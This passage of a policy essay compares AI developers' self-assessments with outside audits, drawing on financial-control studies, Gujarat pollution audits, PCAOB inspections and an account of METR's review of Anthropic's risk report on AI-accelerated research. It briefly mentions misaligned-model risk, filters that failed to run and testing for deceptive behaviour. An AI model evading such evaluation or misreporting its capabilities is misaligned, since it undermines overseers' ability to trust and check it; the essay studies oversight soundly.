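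Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, proposes adding a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for thorough internal evaluation, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most consequential risks, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft argues that the most advanced models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for testing them. Government scientists could, for instance, test a claim about biological weapons against classified information that private auditors would not be allowed to see.

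This goes well beyond what BSA, which represents Microsoft among others, accepted in 2023. It would also stop the final judgement on the riskiest models from depending on the developer's candour or on an auditor the developer had hired.

### What a weak gate costs

A weak initial check may matter little if outsiders will test the product anyway, since they can catch what it missed. A made-up example shows when this is true, though real rates could be very different from the ones used here.

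Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI products have a serious defect, and that outside testing can reveal 50 of these defects. For example, testers who give the hospital assistant enough scanned pages will notice that it omits doses. Testers can't find the other 50 because they lie in the company's practices or appear only in rare conditions. For instance, a vendor may have no way to notice that an update has made its summaries worse, and no test of the current version will show that the vendor lacks this check.

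A self-assessment gate stops 40 per cent of defective products, and an audit gate stops 70 per cent. We assume for now that each gate stops visible and hidden defects equally well. Third-party evaluators then catch 80 per cent of the visible defects that remain.

| | Self-assessment gate | Audit gate |
|---|---|---|
| Defective products at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped at the gate | 40 | 70 |
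| Still there after the gate | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, visible to testers | 30 | 15 |
| Caught by the evaluators | 24 | 12 |
| Defective products that get through | 36 | 18 |

Without any evaluation, 60 defective products would get through the self-assessment gate and 30 would get through the audit gate. Evaluation helps in both cases, but twice as many defective products still get through after self-assessment. The general formula makes the reason clear:

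defective products that get through = 100 × (1 − *g*) × (1 − *v* × *e*)

Here *g* is the share of defective products that the gate stops, *v* is the share of the remaining defects that testers could see, and *e* is the share of those they catch. Evaluation multiplies the number of defects that get past either gate by the same factor, 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it cannot change the ratio between the two numbers.

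Better testing would not fully make up for the weakness of self-assessment, because testing catches only visible defects. Even if the evaluators caught every visible defect, 30 products with hidden defects would still get through after self-assessment, compared with 18 defective products after an audit and ordinary testing.

The result is worse if the gate and the evaluators catch the same defects. Developers often look for faults by running tests, so a self-assessment may mostly find defects that outside testers would have found anyway. Suppose all 40 defects it stops are visible. That leaves 10 visible and 50 hidden defects, of which the evaluators catch eight, so 52 defective products get through. A check at the gate is therefore most useful when it covers what testing misses, such as complaint logs, release records and how the company handles updates.

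The same arithmetic supports auditing only the riskiest products, which is the main way the staged approach would save auditors' time. Suppose auditors have time for 300 of the 1,000 products, the other 700 get only a self-assessment, and the original assumptions otherwise hold. If 80 of the 100 defective products are in the audited group, 24 of them remain after the audits, and 12 of the other 20 remain after self-assessment. That leaves 36 defective products before evaluation and about 22 after it. Auditing all 1,000 products would reduce the final number only to 18 and would require more than three times as many audits.

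This saving depends on choosing the right products to audit. If the audited group contains only 50 of the defective ones, 27 get through. Developers who classify their own products have a reason to keep them out of the audited group, so it is safer to set the level in the contract, as the defence department does, than to rely on the developer's own comparison, as the EU code does. The example also leaves out the 900 sound products. A strict check would delay or reject some of them, and a buyer would have to take that into account.

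These calculations all assume that the evaluators work independently of what the developer tells them, but in practice they often start from the developer's evidence. If they design their tests around an incomplete list of known failures, they will tend to miss the defects that the developer also missed or left out. Suppose this halves the share of visible defects they catch, from 80 to 40 per cent. After the self-assessment gate, they would then catch 12 defective products instead of 24, and 48 would get through. An auditor who corrected the list beforehand would also protect the evaluators from this mistake.

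An honest and complete self-assessment has the opposite effect, because it shows testers where to look. If the vendor admits that its assistant struggles with handwritten notes from one particular clinic, testers can find a defect they would probably have missed. Suppose disclosures like this make three quarters of the remaining defects visible instead of half. Of the 60 defective products that pass the self-assessment gate, 45 are visible, the evaluators catch 36, and 24 get through. Testers can get much of this benefit at less risk if they use the developer's list to add tests but choose the rest themselves, for example by drawing records at random from the hospital's files.

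## Do developers' own assessments report the problems they should?

No one has measured how often AI developers leave serious problems out of their self-assessments. The closest evidence comes from small US public companies, which assess their own internal controls under Section 404(a) but do not need an auditor's attestation. Thousands of them have published these assessments since late 2007. Some later grew large enough to need the attestation, so researchers can see whether their reports changed.

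### Companies without an auditor's check

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. According to a summary on freewritings.law, their sample contained 5,302 companies. They estimated that 9.3 per cent reported effective controls when their controls were ineffective, and that an auditor's attestation would have reduced this to 5.8 per cent.

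A weakness that a company never disclosed does not appear in any database, so Ge and her colleagues had to infer it. The SEC describes their method in the 2020 rule that extended the exemption to more companies. The researchers first identified characteristics associated with ineffective controls. For example, companies that disclose new weaknesses once an auditor starts checking tend to be young and loss-making, with a low market value and few institutional shareholders. The researchers used such characteristics to predict how many exempt companies had ineffective controls, and compared that number with how many disclosed them. They then looked at how reports changed at companies that had outgrown the exemption. The changes implied that 38.1 per cent of the suspected misreporters would have reported correctly with an auditor involved, which accounts for the drop of 3.5 percentage points.

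A young, loss-making company can have excellent controls, so this method can estimate how many companies misreport but can't reliably identify which ones. Its results also suggest that auditors are only modestly effective, since about three in five suspected misreporters would have kept their clean report even after an audit.

Freewritings.law describes the study's 9.3 per cent as a share of the exempt companies that claimed effective controls, while the SEC describes it as a share of all exempt companies. The difference matters because many exempt companies don't claim effective controls. Chen, Didia and Li, in *Does management have incentives to disclose their internal control weaknesses*, counted management reports from 2013 to 2017. Exempt companies' reports admitting a weakness made up 35 to 37 per cent of all reports, including those from larger companies, so they made up at least that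 share of exempt companies' own reports. On the SEC's reading, at least 14 per cent of the favourable statements were wrong.

Those admissions also count in favour of self-assessment. The two studies cover different years, but together they suggest that for each exempt company that wrongly claimed effective controls, roughly four, and possibly more, admitted to weak ones. The admissions probably over-represent problems that are hard to miss. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that a lack of trained accounting staff appeared in 71.5 per cent of unfavourable management assessments for 2021, compared with 48.7 per cent of unfavourable auditors' assessments. In a small company, a shortage of accountants is easier to notice than a check that an accountant has stopped doing.

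Chen and colleagues reach the harsher conclusion that managers have no incentive to disclose weaknesses without an auditor. Their main evidence is that exempt companies' disclosures fell from 1,685 in 2013 to 1,293 in 2017. This is weak support for so strong a claim, because the total number of management reports, from exempt and larger companies together, also fell. As a share of that total, the exempt companies' disclosures fell only from 37.5 to 34.9 per cent.

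Better evidence of an incentive to hide faults comes from a study, summarised by Global Compliance News, of companies that had to correct their accounts. Those that had already reported their weak controls on time were generally more likely to face penalties afterwards than those that had not, apparently because their managers could not claim to have been unaware of the problem. An AI vendor that writes down a known fault takes a similar risk, since a customer's lawyer can later quote the document.

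Ge and colleagues also estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees over the eight years, or about $73,000 each if the sample shared it equally. But by their estimate, companies that misreported lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix the hidden weaknesses, and investors were late to mark down their shares by $935 million. These two losses can't simply be added together, because a late fall in a share price partly moves the loss from early sellers to later buyers. Even so, the lost performance alone is nearly twice the saving. Shareholders of all the exempt companies gained from lower fees, while only the misreporters' shareholders bore the losses from hidden weaknesses. This split could be worse for AI products, because the vendor would save the fee and its customers would suffer many of the errors.

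### Which companies had to correct their accounts

Researchers can also check self-assessments against later events by counting companies that had to restate their accounts, meaning correct published figures. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies were only slightly overrepresented among those that restated, making up almost 64 per cent of them compared with 60 per cent of all companies from 2005 to 2011. The few exempt companies that had volunteered for an auditor's attestation restated less often than the others in every year except 2011. The table also includes figures from GAO's 2025 report and from research cited in the SEC's 2020 rule.

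| Comparison | Without auditor's attestation | With auditor's attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt companies that restated, yearly average for 2005–11 | 8.9% | 7.5% | GAO, 2013 |
| Companies with a material restatement, yearly average for 2014–16 | 2.5% | 2.7% | GAO, 2025 |
| Restating companies that cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, 2022–23 | 73% | 59% | GAO, 2025 |
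| Companies that disclosed a weakness in 2008 and none in 2009 | 30% | 77% | SEC, 2020 |

None of these comparisons isolates the auditor's effect. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful to begin with. The figures for 2014–16 compare small exempt companies with medium-sized audited ones, and leave out emerging growth companies, which are also exempt and restated their accounts at a rate of 4 per cent. The 2022–23 figures come from a sample of 100 restatements that does not represent all companies. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of bad accounts because they include only errors that someone found, and a careful auditor can raise the number by finding more.

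The widest gap is in the last row, which covers repair. Most of the companies without an auditor admitted a weakness and still had one a year later. Some may not have been able to afford the extra accountant. A hospital reading an AI vendor's list of known faults should therefore ask for a date by which each one will be fixed.

Auditors often fail to give warning too. GAO's 2025 report cites a study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on the controls of 34 per cent of them during the period of the unreliable accounts or in the year before. The rest had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem was public. Another study, cited by the SEC, found that such warnings were much rarer. Of the restated accounts for 2010 that came with an auditor's attestation, 96 per cent had a report disclosing no material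 weakness. The figure was 91 per cent by 2013, after the PCAOB's inspectors had begun to press auditors harder on this work.

### Better controls, incomplete reports

Fan, Li and Raghunandan, in *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017), concluded that self-assessment may be a cost-effective alternative to an auditor's attestation for small companies. They studied companies with a market value below $150 million. When companies exempt from the attestation began to assess their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more than at small companies already subject to an auditor's check.

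McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, last revised 2024) reached a similar result in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*. They compared companies that became exempt in 2020, because their revenue was below $100 million, with companies just above that line. The newly exempt companies rarely paid for the attestation voluntarily, and the researchers found no evidence that their controls or accounts got worse. One of their measures was the number of material weaknesses, and a company that stopped noticing its weaknesses once the auditor had gone would look no worse by that measure. But misstatements and unusual accounting adjustments did not increase either, which is harder to attribute to companies overlooking their weaknesses.

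These findings are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues. Suppose a new rule makes 100 small companies assess their own controls, and 40 of them have weak controls. Fifteen of the 40 find the weakness and fix it, 18 find it and report it, and seven miss it or keep quiet. Misstatements fall because 15 companies now have better controls. But 82 companies claim their controls are effective, and seven of them are wrong. If auditors then checked all 100, the estimate by Ge and colleagues implies that two or three of the seven would correct their reports.

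When the SEC extended the exemption from auditor attestation, it estimated that 3.5 per cent of the newly exempt companies might wrongly report effective controls and that a further 15 per cent might stop maintaining effective controls. It still judged the change worthwhile, partly because companies with little revenue restate their accounts less often than others. Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented in the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements*, citing accounting professors who argue that audits detect weaknesses, inform shareholders and also give managers who expect them a reason to build better controls beforehand. If the SEC's estimates are about right, this incentive matters more than what the auditor finds.

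### Anthropic's report on its own acceleration

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, offers the one good opportunity to compare a frontier developer's published self-assessment with the evidence behind it. Among other things, Anthropic assessed how much AI was speeding up its own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangers in each new model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company concluded that its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

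METR, which tests frontier models, then read a private version of the report along with a lot of other unpublished data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

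METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) accepts Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the company had crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out how close the estimated factor of 1.97 was to two and how unsure the company was about it. Readers could not tell that a small error would change the answer, which anyone using the report to decide whether the company needed stronger safeguards would have wanted to know. This does not show that Anthropic published a false statement, since 1.97 is below two and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower.

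A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR put the rate at roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. This does not prove that the August report was wrong, because METR's estimate describes a later month and compares the models' progress with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic had compared its research with what it could do without AI. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

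Anthropic changed its position within days. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede METR's point about July.

METR had also criticised an earlier edition, the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) doubts the report's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also argues that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic was revising the report during the review, so METR published one assessment of the original and another that allowed for the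 changes METR expected. Outside review of this kind can improve a self-assessment as well as judge it.

Anthropic's August report disclosed serious problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with its contractors. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

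In this case, the developer reported the embarrassing fact that its filters had not run, but was too reassuring about the speed-up, which was difficult to estimate. Once staff knew about the filter failure, there was little to interpret. The speed-up estimate depended on judgement, and the company could choose how to describe a figure close to the threshold. If other developers behave similarly, outside checkers should spend more time on developers' estimates and summaries than on the incidents they have already admitted.

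### Product claims that outsiders tested

Claims about ordinary AI products are easier to check, because an outsider can sometimes repeat the test behind them. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of 53 per cent, little better than chance, and that the underlying model suited only academic writing. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

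In an older example, Epic, a supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a study of about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model scored 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it.

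Frontier models show similar gaps. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released version also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores are long out of date, but a claim that is true of one version in one set-up can still be badly wrong about the product that buyers receive.

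### What an audit would catch

A developer's assessment can mislead because someone lied, reported selectively, or made an honest mistake. Outsiders often cannot tell which. Workado might have known that its figure was wrong for most text, or it might never have checked, but customers got a poor tool either way. The cause matters when deciding what kind of check to pay for.

An audit catches a lie if the company's records contradict it. But a company willing to lie may also delete entries from its complaint log, so the auditor would also need to ask customers and former employees for their own records, which the company does not control.

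An audit should be most useful for catching selective reporting, since the missing results usually exist somewhere in the company. The auditor has to check both that each figure is correct and that the assessment is complete. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors above the true level by luck. An auditor who checked only that score would confirm it, and would find the other 26 only by asking for every test the company had run. If Anthropic's public report had gone through such a check, the auditor could have asked the company to include the central estimate and the doubts about it.

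An auditor can find honest mistakes that leave a trace in the company's records, such as a miscalculated average, a test on the wrong version, or a claim about all documents that rests on tests of academic ones. In Workado's case, asking for the evidence behind the 98 per cent figure might have been enough. Other honest mistakes leave no trace in those records. An auditor could have confirmed every figure in Epic's own data and still not have known how the model would perform in Michigan, because only a test on the hospital's own patients could show that.

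If the criteria state what a developer should have tested, an auditor can also notice that the developer never looked for a problem. For example, a hospital could require tests on scanned pages, handwritten notes and records of patients with several allergies. The auditor could then report that the vendor had skipped the handwritten notes, even if nobody yet knew how the assistant handled them.

These cases cannot show how often AI developers' assessments are wrong. They became known because a regulator brought a complaint, a hospital had the data to test a model, or a developer gave an evaluator access. An outsider who repeats a vendor's test and gets the same answer has much less reason to publish it, and outsiders cannot test many other claims. The 9.3 per cent figure for financial controls cannot be applied to AI vendors either, because exempt companies still have an auditor for their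 financial statements and most AI vendors have no equivalent. The vendors' rate could easily be higher, but nobody has measured it.

To measure how often developers' claims are confirmed when checked, someone would have to choose claims without knowing which were doubtful and check them all. NHS England could do this on a small scale. The first 19 suppliers on its notetaking registry each submitted evidence that their product benefits the health service. An independent team could repeat the work behind all 19 submissions and publish how many it confirmed.

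## Can auditors chosen and paid by the developer be relied on?

If NHS England had someone check those 19 submissions, it would matter who chose and paid the checkers. A team hired by the suppliers could lose its next contract for reporting that ten of them had exaggerated, while a team hired by NHS England would lose nothing. In most proposed and existing audits of AI companies, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. In Illinois, for example, a frontier developer will choose and pay its own auditor, although it is not allowed to tie the payment to the result.

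Sceptics argue that the signature of an auditor chosen and paid by the developer may add no information. A developer that can choose among several firms will tend to prefer one known to have been lenient with previous clients, so leniency brings in work. Price competition makes this worse, because the firm that skips the tests can charge the least and readers of its report cannot tell that it did. None of this requires bribery, and Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued in 2002 that even honest accountants cannot stay impartial once they are closely involved in a client's interests.

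A signature of this kind can do more harm than an open self-assessment. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI vendors, 30 make a seriously wrong claim about their product. A strict auditor refuses to sign 24 of the wrong claims, so 76 vendors get a signature and 8 per cent of the signed claims are wrong. A lenient auditor refuses only three, so 97 vendors get a signature and 28 per cent of the signed claims are wrong. A hospital would have expected 30 per cent without any audit, so it learns almost nothing from the lenient one. If it mistakes the lenient audit for a strict one and cuts back its own testing, it is worse off than before.

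The risk to an auditor's reputation does not always stop it from approving bad accounts. It is still the usual reason given for trusting auditors, since a firm known to sign anything would lose the credibility that clients pay for. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company, and it approved the accounts despite that risk. The firm collapsed in 2002 after the scandal. Auditors lose their reputation only over failures that come to light, which may happen years after they earned the fee.

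### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could take more than 15 plants, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

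Many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings, given what they charged. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Some auditors would reportedly supply a report for as little as 10,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

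- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

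Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, as re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, as auditors reported them | 85% | 67% |
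| Highest possible share of auditors' "within the limit" reports that were true | 66% | 92% |

The first two rows come from estimates by Duflo and colleagues, and the third is calculated from them. If 56 readings in 100 are within the limit and auditors report that 85 are, at least 29 of those 85 reports are false. The share of these reports that are true could be lower than the table shows, because auditors may also have reported some readings within the limit as over it. Under the old system, a favourable report therefore raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56 per cent to 66 per cent at most. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

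The auditors' figures for soot and dust were especially implausible. Under the old system, auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit and only 7 per cent above it, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The new system did not completely stop auditors from reporting too many readings just below the limit.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants responded to honest audits because they had reason to fear the regulator, which usually threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely threatened to close a plant that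 was slightly over.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the experiment did not test this by random assignment. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors and the people who check them would eventually start to collude.

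### What carries over to AI

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it directly. Gujarat's auditors already had to hold the right degrees and certificates and rotate between clients, and they could lose their licences, but those rules had not kept them honest. This matters for AI because much of the discussion about auditors concerns their qualifications.

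Repeating a sample of the work would also help with an AI product, but it would be harder than re-measuring smoke. A second team could run a fresh sample of records through the same version of the hospital assistant and count the summaries that omit a dose. Even if both teams were honest, their results would differ by chance. If the assistant omits a dose in 4 per cent of summaries and each team reads 200, the results will differ by three percentage points or more about one time in six. An accuracy bonus would therefore need large samples or many audits, or it would mostly reward luck.

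Random assignment of auditors is the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy for frontier models. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the experiment each year, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to assign them to. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier developers. They also note that reputation restrains auditors more when there are few of them, but that recent American history shows this is not enough.

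AI audits often lack two other conditions that were present in Gujarat. First, the plants had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so an auditor who misreported a reading was clearly lying. An AI auditor can mislead without writing anything false, by agreeing to examine only the parts of a product that work. Second, the regulator could close a plant, whereas the hospital may be the only one able to act on a bad report about its assistant.

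### What inspectors find in financial audits

American public companies also pay their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects their audits. Its inspections show how client-paid auditors perform when someone checks them. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion.

Across the Big Four accounting firms, that share fell from 26 per cent in the 2023 inspections to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Deloitte and EY were each at 5 per cent, PwC at 9 and KPMG at 13. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse, at 34 and 33 per cent.

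Audits of brokerage firms were even worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The inspectors examined 103 audits by 61 firms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

A faulty audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG, which found serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 audits reviewed. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the failure rates probably overstate the problem across all audits. Still, these firms sell a similar service under similar rules, and their failure rates range from one in twenty to one in three. Payment by the client cannot explain that difference, since clients pay all of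 the firms.

BDO and Grant Thornton are also accredited auditors for AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. Their AI audits may be better or worse than their financial audits, but buyers have no inspection reports from which to judge.

The fall in the Big Four's rate is disputed. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, treats it as a sign of meaningful progress. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is much more suspicious. Its author calculates that the odds of such a fall from 2024 to 2025 by chance alone are about 1 in 14,000, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Over the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

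Audit firms can privately contest the PCAOB's draft findings before they are published. Some may have done so successfully, but this is speculation because the process is confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. An inspector for AI auditors should therefore have secure funding and be required to publish any findings it drops after a firm objects.

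### SOC 2 reports and New York's hiring audits

SOC 2 reports, which AI vendors are more likely to show a hospital, get weaker scrutiny. The accounting firm that issues them undergoes peer review, but it generally chooses and pays its reviewer, just as the vendor chooses and pays the accounting firm. Peer reviewers publish no SOC 2 deficiency rates that a buyer could compare with the PCAOB's.

One risk is the templated report, in which a firm reuses the same tests and clean results for one client after another and changes little except the name. The hospital sees only one report and so can't notice the repetition, though an inspector who read 50 reports from the same firm would notice it quickly. Some software companies add to the risk by preparing vendors for the examination and then introducing them to an accounting firm, which depends on the software company for its next referral as well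 as on the vendor for its fee.

The AICPA is considering how private equity investment and technology affect auditors' independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). An investor could, for example, own stakes in both an accounting firm and the software company that sends it clients.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates to have had an independent auditor examine it for bias within the past year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

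*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs is covered, and outsiders can't easily check.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. It had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. This is evidence of weak enforcement, but it doesn't show whether the auditors were honest. To find that out, someone would have to repeat a random sample of the audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

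### Who may audit a frontier developer

Under the White House accord, six companies have until 31 December to engage outside auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord does not name any auditors or define who qualifies.

Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her examples are a firm that helped design the controls it later examines and one that agrees to leave major risks out of its scope. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and have their own work reviewed. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from within the assessment business, also calls for rules and argues that they would keep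 careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both writers come from firms that sell assessments and would gain from rules that favour established firms, so any qualifications they propose need close scrutiny. But their complaint about the accord is correct, and the point about undercutting matches what happened in Gujarat, where the usual price did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

Defining a qualified auditor is difficult. For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or related fields. The interviewees agreed that the work needs technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and an understanding of risk management. They doubted that one person could have all three in depth and recommended mixed teams.

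The interviewees agreed on much less about practice. Some, especially those with experience in finance, thought "audit" should have a strict meaning, while others used the word loosely for whatever services they sold. They supported accreditation or certification but disagreed about who should grant it, and some feared it would not make the work consistent enough to be more effective. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they do suggest that a rule requiring "a qualified AI auditor" would currently mean little unless it specified the qualifications.

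Groves and colleagues also define independence more strictly than the international product standards do. In their glossary, a third party has no contract with the company under review, and an auditor under contract to the developer is a second party. By that definition, hardly any of the audits that American laws and the accord envisage would be third-party audits, though Groves and colleagues accept that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

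### Access and the right to publish

A developer can influence even an auditor it doesn't pay, because it controls what the auditor sees. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the decision with the developer. The forum also distinguishes between assessors who check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions and those who apply independent methods. A developer that expected independent methods to produce unfavorable results could ask only for a check of its own tests.

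Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that several companies have voluntarily let outsiders test models before release. An evaluator that relies on such invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if it charges nothing. One such evaluator, METR, said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used free model access and computing credits.

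Anthropic now offers METR more access than most evaluators get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. This comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank cannot ask its regulator's examiners to leave.

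Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

In METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the categories it had described in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR used that freedom to make clear how much key evidence was missing, and it listed which kinds it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding information was that it could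 help other developers move faster.

Readers therefore know that the report has a gap and roughly where it is, which is far better than not being told about the cuts. They still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator with the same access could test that without publishing any secrets.

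Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Some evidence suggests it can. METR publicly criticised how Anthropic had described the acceleration of its research, and Anthropic still gave METR wider access. But this single case shows little about what would happen if an evaluator's finding threatened to delay a major release. Anthropic chose METR, wrote many of the terms, and apparently has no legal duty to renew them.

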